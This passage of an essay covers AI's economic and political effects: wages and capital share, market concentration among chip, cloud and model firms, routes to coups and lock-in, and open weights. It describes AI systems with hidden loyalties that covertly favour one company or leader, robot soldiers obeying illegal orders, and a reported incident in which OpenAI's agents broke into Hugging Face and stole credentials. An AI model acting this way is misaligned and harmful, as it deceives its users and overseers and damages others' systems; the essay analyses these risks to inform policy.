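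Restrepo still expects workers as a group to earn more than they did before AI. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce what they produced before. In a competitive market, they could not earn more there than in the AI economy, because that would mean employers were wasting their labour. Total wages must therefore be at least as high as before, though individual workers could lose badly. If compute is plentiful and each new job can be automated only once algorithms improve, wages in an occupation drop suddenly when AI masters its last task. If compute is scarce, employers automate gradually and total wages rise throughout.

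The zone without AI would also need land, energy and materials. If the AI economy had bid up their prices, workers in the zone could not produce as much as before. In *Discussion*, a commentary on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise a related objection about scarce minerals and call the gains to workers "much less assured". They also point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation. People today already benefit from partial automation, and his argument does not guarantee that they would gain further from full automation. In the past, wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

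Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing so fast. Ordinary processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Improvement in the graphics chips that run AI has slowed less, but they face the same physical limits. If chips stop improving, companies can add compute only by spending more, and it would still be cheaper to have people do many of the jobs that AI could do.

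### Could labour's share fall to zero?

Trammell and Patel expect the share of income going to owners of capital to approach 100%. A sequel, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, argues that every standard economic model of automation produces this result if automation goes far enough. If machines can do everything people can and far outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect more income than workers.

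Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise the capital share, perhaps to 70%, but thinks reaching 100% requires much stronger assumptions. Unless machines become perfect substitutes for people, capital would have to grow without limit for its share to reach 100%. Investors will keep adding capital only while it earns enough to cover depreciation and compensate them for waiting. The rapid progress that lets AI replace workers also makes last year's chips obsolete. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value each year and investors want 3% for waiting, the equipment must earn 33% a year, however much of it already exists.

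Zvi complains in *Dos Capital* that economic arguments about AI often leave key assumptions unstated, so here are some numbers for this one. Suppose the elasticity is 2, the capital share starts at 40%, and the capital stock is worth three years of output, roughly as in rich countries now. Capital then earns about 13% a year before depreciation. If investors need 10%, with 5% to cover wear and 5% for waiting, they stop adding capital once the amount per worker has roughly tripled. The capital share is then 53%, and the hundredfold increase in the earlier example never happens. For capital to grow without limit, AI would also have to make the economy nearly twice as productive, or more than six times as productive if investors need Albrecht's 33%. A higher elasticity would lower both figures. AI that can do most jobs could plausibly double productivity, so Albrecht's objection depends mainly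 on how fast the equipment goes out of date.

Another objection is that people may want some things only from other people. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose work is valuable because a human does it. If rich consumers spent a fifth of their income on human performers, carers and teachers, labour's share of income could not fall much below a fifth, however much compute there was. Restrepo replies that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a much better AI doctor because it wasn't human. Most parents would not, but medicine is an easy case for him because patients mainly want to get well, while sports fans want to watch people compete.

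### Who owns the capital

A rising capital share would make incomes more unequal if ownership stayed as it is. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded stocks, according to Trammell and Patel. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stocks. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

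If all capital became equally productive and wages disappeared, US income would be as unequal as wealth is now, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.75. The highest ever recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect an even wider gap, because AI would mainly raise the earnings of companies, which the rich own. Poorer families hold much of their wealth in their homes, which play no part in making chips or robots.

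The gap could then keep growing. Rich people tend to save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. If two equal fortunes grow at 6% and 8% a year, the second will be about 2.5 times as large as the first after fifty years. Today, heirs who spend their inheritance can still earn a salary, and newcomers can get rich by working or founding companies. If AI did the work and founded the companies, people could no longer earn money in these ways.

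Many small savers also can't invest in AI companies directly. Private companies' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and Trammell and Patel think one reason is the growing importance of secret technology. Outsiders can't easily judge what a company's unpublished methods are worth, so the company raises money from a few large investors who can. Small savers get some exposure through listed companies such as Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. AI could make it easier to pool small savings and invest them well, which would narrow the gap between small savers and large investors.

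Poor countries would face the same problem. They have been able to catch up with rich countries partly because they had many workers whose output rose quickly with modern equipment. If machines could run without workers, that advantage would disappear, and each country's income would depend mostly on the capital it already owned. Oil and minerals would not make up for the loss soon, since natural resources account for only about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of those in developing countries.

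This would not necessarily happen in a country that taxed capital and shared out the proceeds. But Albrecht warns that investors would respond to a capital tax by building less capital, which would lower wages for as long as people still worked. Very rich owners might also gain enough political influence to block the tax.

### Where profit can last

A company can keep earning large profits only if something stops competitors from copying its product and selling it for less. In AI, such barriers could exist in chips, data centres, models or distribution, and they differ from one to the next.

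Chips have the highest barriers to entry. Korinek and Vipra (2024) write in *Concentrating Intelligence* that designing a leading chip takes huge research spending, and that several steps in making one depend on one or very few companies. They cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. The 83% cited earlier is Nvidia's share of the wider AI chip market, which includes other kinds of chips, such as those Google and Amazon design for themselves. These probably threaten Nvidia's profits more than another graphics chip would.

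Data centres are expensive, but anyone with money, land and electricity can build one if Nvidia will sell them the chips. The main advantages of the leading owners, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are money, existing customers and early claims on power and chips.

Models are the hardest case to judge. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Training a model costs the same however many customers it has. If training costs $10 billion, a developer with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while a developer with 10 million has to recover $1,000. The larger developer can charge less, attract more customers and spend more on the next model.

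A year later the same two economists found fierce competition instead. Fourteen companies had models better than the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of everything else in 2023. On a public leaderboard where users compare answers from competing models, OpenAI's best model would beat Google's about 52% of the time and fifth-placed Meta's 57%. Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

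When customers can hardly tell products apart, each seller has an incentive to undercut the others until the price covers only the cost of serving one more customer. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market was close to it. Low prices are good for users, but they don't let developers recover their training costs, so this competition may not last. If some developers run out of money, the survivors will have more power to raise prices. One company could also come to dominate if, for example, its users' data improved its model and the better model attracted more users. The monopoly predicted earlier could therefore still emerge, despite the fierce competition of 2024.

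Distribution means reaching customers through products they already use. At the end of 2023, Microsoft collected 30% of spending on generative AI, mostly by selling OpenAI's models, while OpenAI collected 39%. A company that controls office software or phones can demand a share of the income from any model that runs on them, and it can switch models more easily than its customers can switch products.

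The same companies often have a stake in more than one layer. Korinek and Vipra list Microsoft as an investor in OpenAI, Inflection and Mistral, and list Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet as investors in Anthropic. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including its founders, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. The deal drew the attention of antitrust authorities because it looked like a disguised takeover. So developers that compete fiercely for customers may send part of their profits to the same few shareholders.

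### What the companies earn

So far, the largest profits have come from chips. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier, with $107.6 billion of it from data centres. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8%, and its net income was $65.3 billion, or about 56% of revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

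These profits show that Nvidia has great power over prices, but they don't prove that AI has created as much value as Nvidia's customers hope. Much of the revenue comes from companies that are building data centres because they expect future sales. If those sales disappoint, the companies will buy fewer chips, which would hurt Nvidia because it has promised to buy $390 billion of supplies and capacity, much of it memory. If demand holds up, the same contracts could leave less memory for Nvidia's competitors.

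Nvidia's customers are becoming more varied. The largest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in the quarter, up 71% from a year earlier. Smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, up 195%. Ownership of data centres is therefore probably spreading somewhat, but nearly all the new owners pay Nvidia.

Revenue at the model companies is harder to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic often report revenue as a run rate, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's run rate reportedly rose from about $1 billion to about $9 billion during 2025, but a company growing that fast takes in less than half of its final run rate over the year. Run rates can also mislead because a company may count sales through a cloud partner either in full or after subtracting the partner's share. They don't measure profit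 either, since a developer can spend more than its entire revenue on training.

OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in revenue in 2025. Nvidia took in more than four times as much in a single quarter that autumn. On those figures, a company could lead the market for AI models and still collect far less than its main supplier, though the gap has probably narrowed since, because the model companies were growing faster.

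OpenAI's models accounted for about 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023 if Microsoft's sales are counted, while Google had 7%. Those figures are too old to describe the market now, but closed models still account for about 96% of its revenue, according to the Mozilla figures cited earlier.

### How much of the value reaches users

Revenue measures what users pay, which can be much less than what AI is worth to them. Economists call the difference consumer surplus. If a lawyer pays $20 for a service that saves her $200 of work, she keeps $180 of the value. Competition may then force her to lower her fees, which would pass part of that $180 on to her clients.

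Falling prices have left much of the value with users. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 18 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023, or about 80% a year. The newer models were also better and more than three times as fast, so the price of GPT-4's original level of ability must have fallen even further.

The leading company has also changed often. Anthropic briefly held first place on the public leaderboard in March 2024. That summer Google overtook OpenAI, and OpenAI released a new version within a week to take first place back. The top companies' best models were still close together in spring 2026. A company that can lose its lead in a few months can't safely charge customers the full value of its model.

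Open models limit prices even for people who never use them. According to Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up*, dozens of companies run these models for customers, generally at less than a tenth of the per-token price of frontier models. He argues that a huge number of users would switch if the leading companies raised their prices fivefold overnight. He compares open models to generic medicines, which force drug companies to cut the price of old treatments and earn their profits from new ones. If the comparison holds, a frontier developer can charge a high price only for what open models can't yet do, and because open models follow within months, it has to keep adding new capabilities.

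Alderson says he would pay ten times today's prices without hesitation. If so, AI companies now receive at most a tenth of what their models are worth to him. One enthusiastic programmer is poor evidence about the whole market, and many people would stop using AI for some tasks if the price doubled. But heavy professional users probably get much more value than they pay for, and a company without competitors would have good reason to raise prices to capture more of that value.

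The limit on prices could weaken. Alderson points to stricter licences as well as Meta's and Alibaba's retreat from open release. Large companies that use Kimi K2.6, for example, have to display its name prominently in their products. That condition is easy to meet, but a developer could use the same kind of licence to demand a share of revenue from companies that host its model. He also thinks rising training costs could leave only a handful of developers, and that China might merge its developers into one or two, as it did with its train makers. He acknowledges that better hardware could instead make a good enough model cheaper to train, which would bring in new competitors.

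### What one owner would need

For a very small group to receive most of the value of AI, three fractions have to be large at once:

*group's share = share of value that sellers keep × one company's share of sellers' income × group's share of that company*

The group would receive only 12.5% of the value if each fraction were 50%, and 51% if each were 80%. The formula counts profits made at any layer, and it treats a company that uses its own AI as selling to itself.

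Sellers could keep 80% of the value only if users had no cheap alternative. The best open models would have to fall too far behind to do valuable work, and the frontier companies would have to stop undercutting one another. Even a monopolist that charged everyone the same price would leave some value with the customers who would have paid more. To capture that too, it would have to charge each customer according to what the model was worth to them, or stop selling access and use the model to compete with its customers. For example, a company whose AI could design drugs might earn more from patents on the drugs than from subscriptions.

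One company would also have to keep most of the sellers' income, which Nvidia, the cloud companies and the model developers now share. A developer with a lasting lead could bargain harder with its suppliers or design its own chips, but it would still need TSMC or another manufacturer to make them. Nvidia could move into models, but it would then compete with its own customers. Runaway improvement in one company's AI research could let that company take most of the income, because no supplier or competitor could offer customers anything close to its model.

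How much of an AI company's value goes to a small group depends on who owns the company. Founders and a few investors can hold most of a private firm. When a company lists its shares, pension funds and ordinary savers usually buy some of them, so even a monopoly might pay millions of shareholders. The 42% of Americans who own no stocks and most people in poorer countries would still not be among them. A government could use taxes to reduce the small group's share further, unless the group could stop it.

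Sellers now seem furthest from the 80% mark in the first fraction, because prices have fallen steeply and buyers can switch between several companies. If a leading developer raised the price of an existing model several-fold and kept most of its customers, that would be a clear warning.

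## How could control of AI become political control by a few people, or one?

Control of AI could become political control if it let a few people rule without anyone else's cooperation. A legislature can tax a rich AI company or break it up, but only while officials collect the tax and police enforce the law. If AI did the work of officials and police, whoever commanded it could suddenly seize the government. A government could also gradually stop serving its citizens once it no longer needed their work or taxes. Today's AI can't support either route, and both would require institutions to give it a great deal of responsibility first.

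### Why rulers have needed other people

Even dictators rely on others to stay in power, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A general who wants to overthrow a government has to persuade soldiers to take part, and a president who gives an illegal order needs an official to carry it out. In 1973 Richard Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official dismissed the prosecutor, but the resignations caused an outcry, and Nixon left office within a year.

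People outside government have leverage too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service. A state also needs most people to pay taxes and obey voluntarily, because it could never police everyone at once. Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend the vote.

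Advanced AI could supply much of that labour. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest AI company will have about 10²³ operations a second by 2030, and estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between a million and 10 billion copies. Restrepo uses higher estimates for the brain, which would give only 100,000 to 10 million copies. But AI can work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times as many as the average American worker, so even 100,000 copies would do the work of about half a million people. That could staff a very large ministry, but patrolling a city would also require robots, which still need significant technical progress before they can match people at physical work.

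Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup more likely once such AI exists: AI loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

### AI that answers to one leader

Heads of state and military commanders have legitimate authority to give orders to robot soldiers, but those orders could conflict with the law. Davidson and colleagues imagine a government that hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. Its engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. In some situations, the robots would therefore carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused.

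A popular president might also replace civil servants with AI that puts presidential instructions first and does little to check that they are legal. That would help the president watch opponents and spread propaganda, even if the army stayed out of politics.

Training AI to obey the law would block the most obvious abuses. It would help less in a constitutional crisis, when the courts and the president disagree about what the law is. AI may also know less about the situation than a human official would, which would make it easier to mislead. And a leader with enough support in the legislature could change the law first.

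Militaries have good reason to be careful, because a robot that might obey the wrong person is dangerous to its own side. Leaders also sometimes accept limits on their own power. George Washington declined to seek a third term, and most of his successors followed his example long before the constitution required it. But competition with other countries pushes militaries to move quickly. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

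Suppliers could refuse to sell AI unless legal safeguards are in place, though the government may punish them for refusing. Courts can protect a supplier, as one did for Anthropic after the US government's ban, but that ruling came about six months later.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its users while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think a senior executive at a leading AI company is most likely to build such a system, though an official or a foreign government could also try. The danger would be greatest if armies and ministries then adopted the company's systems.

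For now, it would be very hard to secretly train an AI to be loyal to one person or a small group. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but the deception is basic and easy to discover. Building something more reliable would take a team of skilled people, any of whom could report it. That protection weakens if AI takes over an AI company's research, because an executive could then give the work to AI instead of employees. An AI with a secret loyalty could also help build the same loyalty into the next generation.

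Inspectors could try to catch it by watching how a model behaves in a wide range of situations, studying its internal calculations or searching its training data. Nobody knows whether detection will improve faster than concealment. Detection would work best if inspectors had full access and AI as good as the company's own. A rival developer could provide that AI, so a monopolist could deceive everyone more easily.

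Hidden loyalty is the most speculative of the three dangers. It requires AI that pursues one person's interests flexibly for years, and that person has to trust it. An executive who feared the AI might have its own aims would have reason not to try this.

### Exclusive access

If everyone had equally capable AI, people could use it to resist one another's attempts to take power. Davidson and colleagues expect that access to capable AI will instead narrow, first to fewer developers and then to fewer people within each one.

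Rising costs could drive developers out. Spending on the largest training runs was growing about 2.5-fold a year when Davidson and colleagues wrote. A government might also merge the remaining developers. If one developer gained a runaway lead in AI research, that would also concentrate control of AI, even without a merger. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automatic.

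Other trends favour more developers. The compute needed for a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year, so a developer that stays a year behind can spend much less than the leader. It can match this year's $1 billion model next year for about $330 million, while the new frontier model costs $2.5 billion. By one count, only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. Davidson and colleagues nevertheless think the pressures towards fewer developers are stronger.

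Having several developers would not help much if each gave its best AI to only a handful of people. Employees now need powerful models to do their research. If AI did the research, a company could cut off most employees' access, and its chief executive could demand an unrestricted version, citing productivity or security. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos shows how a company can restrict access for a good safety reason, although competitors sold systems nearly as good.

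The three dangers make one another worse. An executive with exclusive access to the best AI could more easily make it secretly loyal to themselves, and that system could then give the executive its full abilities while providing weaker help to everyone else. This is the main reason several independent developers matter, even when their products seem interchangeable. Davidson and colleagues want armies to buy AI from more than one developer and no single person to command enough of it to stage a coup.

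### Why coups are rare in mature democracies

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, which is the best historical reason to doubt a sudden seizure of power. But a coup can take very few soldiers. According to figures cited by 80,000 Hours, sixty soldiers removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Forces that small succeed when no one else intervenes.

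Political scientists describe a coup as a coordination game. Each military unit wants to be on the winning side, so it acts on what it expects the others to do. In an established democracy, officers expect other officers to defend the constitution, so the plotters never appear to be winning. In a weaker state, a few soldiers at the radio station may convince the rest of the military that the government has already fallen.

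Machines with a fixed loyalty would not make that calculation. The historical record comes entirely from armies of people, so it would offer little reassurance to a country whose army consisted mostly of such machines. If only part of the army had been automated, the human units would still have to decide whether to resist, and their expectations would still favour the constitution. Plotters would need enough AI to overpower those units, or good enough deception to keep them confused. Democracies therefore have real protection until they automate most of their armed forces, provided the remaining people keep control of enough weapons.

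It offers less protection against an elected leader who removes the checks on his own power bit by bit. Democracies rarely become dictatorships, but it has happened. AI could help such a leader find weaknesses in the constitution, write propaganda and replace reluctant officials. There might be no single day when soldiers had to choose a side.

### When the state no longer needs its citizens

Citizens could also lose power without anyone planning to take it. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future state funded by AI with one funded by oil. Governments in most rich countries gain from educating people and keeping them healthy, because productive workers pay more tax. A ruler who relies on oil income needs only enough workers to get the oil to port.

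Governments could come to rely more on taxing profits than wages if labour's share of national income fell. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, and workers receive 60% of national income. Wages then provide 69% of its revenue. If labour's share fell to 10%, wages would provide 14% of revenue and profits 86% at the same tax rates. The government would gain more by serving the interests of a few AI companies than by training a million nurses. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching for this shift. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

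Oil money does not always ruin a country. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by one man since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute generous welfare in states like Oman partly to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would have the same effect on a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. A ruler who had provided welfare to prevent a revolt could also return to repression once the threat of revolt passed.

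Norway did better without a revolt. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each resident. But Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found the oil, and Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. The comparison is fairly encouraging for countries that are already democracies, because they would need to keep their institutions working through the change, which is easier than building them afterwards.

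Pensioners are another reason to doubt that people must work to have political power. Many take more from the government than they pay in, yet politicians court them because they vote. But their votes count because human officials, judges and police enforce the result. Pensioners are also a minority, and they have working children. Voting alone might not protect a whole population that had nothing to withhold, especially if the government had replaced those officials with AI.

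Kulveit and colleagues think citizens could lose control of government even where elections continue, because their influence over taxation, the security forces and the law could weaken together. An AI-run police force might reduce crime, and AI-written laws might close loopholes, so each change could be popular. Yet the police could also prevent protests before they began, and the laws could become too complicated for citizens to use without AI help. Politicians might keep the formal right to decide while relying on advice they could not check. Humans might then govern in name only at every level, with politicians having no more real power than anyone else.

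In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues that rich countries built welfare states partly to prevent socialist revolutions, and that their elites would have less reason to keep funding them once they needed neither workers nor soldiers. He also worries that a dominant AI company could threaten a whole country by cutting off its access, as OpenAI did on a smaller scale when it stopped supplying Cursor. Carvalho presents his scenario as a tail risk, a very bad but unlikely outcome.

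All of this takes longer if businesses and governments adopt AI slowly. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes one possible future in which progress runs into bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up and governments adapt without much difficulty. Slow adoption would help by giving voters time to pass laws while the state still needed voters, but the state would still have an incentive to ignore them later.

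### Apex AI and Project Fortress

80,000 Hours combines the fast and slow routes in an invented story about an American company, Apex AI. In 2029 Apex builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Its systems improve very rapidly, and within months competitors, including some in China, start to do the same. The US government fears that China will use its larger industrial base to get ahead, so it merges all American AI development into a classified programme, Project Fortress, under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

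By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue and unemployment is rising. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and makes the main decisions on military AI, infrastructure and the redistribution of income. Most citizens can use only limited consumer versions. The president then proposes to block a merger between Apex and Paradox AI that would give the combined company 60% of the computing used for AI in the United States. The council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory if the merger is blocked, so the proposal fails. All the council's AI runs on Apex's technology and subtly favours Apex in ways that weaker models can't detect. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers, most of which use Apex or Paradox models, hear that the merger is good for the country.

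In one scenario, the American economy has tripled by 2035 and other countries have stagnated. Executives' AI systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate them and decide what the other members see. The executives could seize power openly but don't need to, because every major decision already goes their way.

| What the story assumes | Main reason to doubt it |
|---|---|
| Automated research makes AI improve very rapidly | Shortages of chips or good ideas could slow it |
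| The government merges all US developers | It could hire several of them as contractors |
| Apex supplies the whole council | The other six members have reason to want independent advice |
| AI companies provide most federal revenue within three years | Firms may take much longer to replace workers |
| Nobody finds the bias towards Apex | Former rivals and outside auditors would look for it |
| The president, Congress, courts and voters give way | They would be giving up their own power |
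| Other countries stagnate | China began its own rapid progress within months of Apex |

The last assumption fits badly with the start of the story, where China is only months behind in 2029. It is hard to see why China's economy would then stand still for six years while America's grew by an average of 20% a year. The United States now produces about a quarter of world output. Six years of such growth would roughly triple its economy, but even if no other economy grew, its share would rise to only about half.

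Political resistance would also be stronger than the story suggests. There would be three federal elections between 2029 and 2035, and a president who loses a fight with a council can still replace the officials on it. Other technology companies, generals and senators would lose influence to Apex, so they would have reason to resist. 80,000 Hours accepts that powerful people will fight to keep their power, but answers that they have to recognise the threat first. Fear of China and biased advice could prevent that, and some would expect to share in the gains. This answer holds only if nearly everyone uses AI advisers from the same two companies, because one good foreign or open model could expose the bias.

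If each of the seven assumptions had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole story would have a 21% chance of happening. At 60% each, the chance would be less than 3%. These numbers are only illustrations, and 80,000 Hours does not offer the story as a forecast. Power could also become concentrated by other routes, so the wider danger is not as unlikely as the Apex story. But the story requires both a technical breakthrough and a long series of institutional failures, and people could interrupt it at several points.

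### One government project or several

The idea of merging all American AI developers has support outside fiction. By the end of 2024, a US congressional commission had called for a Manhattan Project for AI, named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Supporters want to pool the country's chips, keep the weights away from spies and stop American companies from racing one another. A single project might also reduce other risks from AI.

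Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds these benefits less certain than they look. One project would remove most racing among Western companies, but regulation could also reduce it, and companies sometimes compete to be safer. Pooling chips might increase the American lead over China. It might also prompt China to merge its own developers, and bureaucracy might slow the American project. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help protecting them, but it would be a more valuable target.

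A single project would more clearly concentrate power. It would have no competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and no commercial need to sell its best AI to the public. It would also work closely with the president and the security services. If several companies developed AI, an official who wanted to misuse it would have to win over more than one of them, or do without the other companies' AI.

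A government could design a single project to limit these dangers. The project might train only the basic models and let many companies adapt and sell them, and the law could bar it from lobbying or buying media companies. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because a powerful enough project could ignore them. A monopoly also loses nothing immediately if it stops selling to the public, because it has no competitors to take its customers.

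Forethought argues that centralisation is not inevitable. Some people support it because they think it will happen anyway and want to shape it early. But high training costs alone do not force developers to merge. If training costs $100 billion and the market is worth $300 billion, two developers could split the market and each make $50 billion after training costs. Governments can also control military technology through contracts, as they do with aircraft manufacturers.

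A runaway lead would be harder to deal with. Forethought suggests making the leader sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best model. Effective compute counts improvements in method as well as the amount of computation. If spending grows 2.5-fold and methods become three times as efficient each year, a tenfold gap is a little over a year of progress. That is longer than any lag measured for open models in 2026, so the rule would do little today. It would matter if the leader began to pull away, though by then a year's lead might be very dangerous.

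Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, but it calls the question very unclear. The answer depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought's note puts the chance of catastrophe from that cause below 10%, lower than many others do, and someone who put it much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for less racing. Forethought also admits that it may be wrong about whether several companies can protect their weights. The case against a single project is still fairly strong, because such a project depends on both good design and continued restraint from the people in charge.

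An international project would spread control of AI among governments. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines this option, though the series is unfinished and Forethought does not plan to continue it. The governments could watch one another, but citizens outside the project would still have no alternative supplier of AI.

### Why such power could last

Dictatorships have usually changed because the dictator died, another country intervened or society changed. Caplan noted that the deaths of Stalin and Mao had this effect. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could remove these sources of change and let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions. They claim only that this would become technically possible, and don't predict that anyone will do it.

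To last, a regime would have to preserve its goals. A constitution is short, and later judges can reinterpret it. An AI system could store a much fuller account of what the founders wanted and apply it to new cases, and error-correcting copies in many places would protect it from accidents. The regime would also need the AI systems that served it to stay faithful to those goals. They might drift as they learned, but the regime could restart an original version from storage and use it to judge a difficult case.

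The regime could also put the question to several versions and follow the majority. If each of five versions has an independent 10% chance of judging wrongly, the chance that at least three do so is about 0.9%. This works only against random errors, because if all five learned the same mistaken lesson from the same events, they would all give the same wrong answer. A cautious regime could keep them away from such events, or even stop new research and philosophy, but it would then be less able to cope with surprises.

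Finally, the regime would have to survive its enemies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the regime already dominates the world economically and militarily, or that most great powers have agreed to create it. Loyal AI could then outnumber everyone else and watch for attempts to build weapons or a rival institution. Strikes would have no effect on an economy that ran without workers. Similar methods could also keep a democracy from collapsing or enforce a ban on terrible weapons.

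The argument is strongest for a world government and much weaker for a coup in one country, where other states could still interfere. It also depends on engineers being able to give AI lasting goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. If they can't, the AI might eventually turn on the ruler who relied on it, and that might leave ordinary people no freer.

Even with reliable AI, a new ruler would not be secure at first. Until machines could run the power stations, repair the data centres and make new chips, the regime would depend on the technicians who do that work now. Those technicians, some of them in other countries, could still refuse to do it.

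## Which of these futures would open weights prevent?

Open weights would prevent only one of these futures outright, in which a supplier cuts people off from AI they depend on, and only for work that a published model can do. They would also limit what a few sellers could charge, though they might increase the profits of the companies that own the chips. They would do much less about a runaway leader, a legal ban or a political takeover, because withholding the weights is only one way to keep AI from other people.

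### Four ways to exclude people

An owner has exclusive weights if nobody else has a copy of the model. Publishing the weights removes that advantage, but not three others the owner may have. It has exclusive compute if nobody else has enough chips to run the model at the same scale or to train its successor. It has exclusive legal permission if the law lets it do things others may not, and exclusive claims on income if the profits go only to its shareholders.

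Whether open weights would prevent a feared future depends on which of the four advantages that future needs. They prevent it only if it can't happen without exclusive weights. A company that wants to cut off a customer needs exclusive weights, because a customer with its own copy can carry on working. But a government that wants to keep AI from the public can pass a law or ration chips even if the public has the weights.

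It also matters whose weights are open. Because open-weight models trail the frontier, whatever the leaders have added in recent months remains exclusive.

### When Hugging Face's suppliers refused

The best evidence for open weights comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in how the site processed datasets and let them run their own code on one of its machines. They then stole credentials for its cloud systems and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend.

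To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). As described earlier, they first tried closed models, whose filters blocked the work. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) identifies those models as Claude Opus and Fable.

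The open model that replaced them was Nvidia's compressed version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to Brookings. Willison notes that the model carries the MIT licence, which lets people use and change it for almost any purpose. The attackers' data and the stolen credentials also never left Hugging Face's systems.

The refusal depended on Anthropic having exclusive control of its model's weights. Its filters run on its own servers, so they apply only to people who send requests there. Z.ai could not have refused, because Hugging Face already had a copy of its model's weights.

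Fortune (2026) reports that the choice of a Chinese model attracted even more attention than the attack. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that Hugging Face had tried American models first. An American provider could have kept this customer by vetting its security team in advance and switching off the filters for them, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun programmes of this kind. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, so that they don't have to apply for access during one.

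The case is limited as evidence in other ways. Hugging Face earns its money from open models, and nobody has reported running the same log through an unfiltered closed model, which might have done better. Hugging Face also had its own chips. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether a small company without an expensive server could do the same, and another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers would run GLM-5.2 well enough. If that is right, many businesses could afford this protection, though they would still need someone who knew how to use it.

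### Being able to leave

Any business that depends on one supplier could protect itself in the same way. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), advises developers to keep a second, open model ready even if they normally pay for a closed one. A company that starts looking for a replacement only after it loses access may need weeks to test one and rewrite its software.

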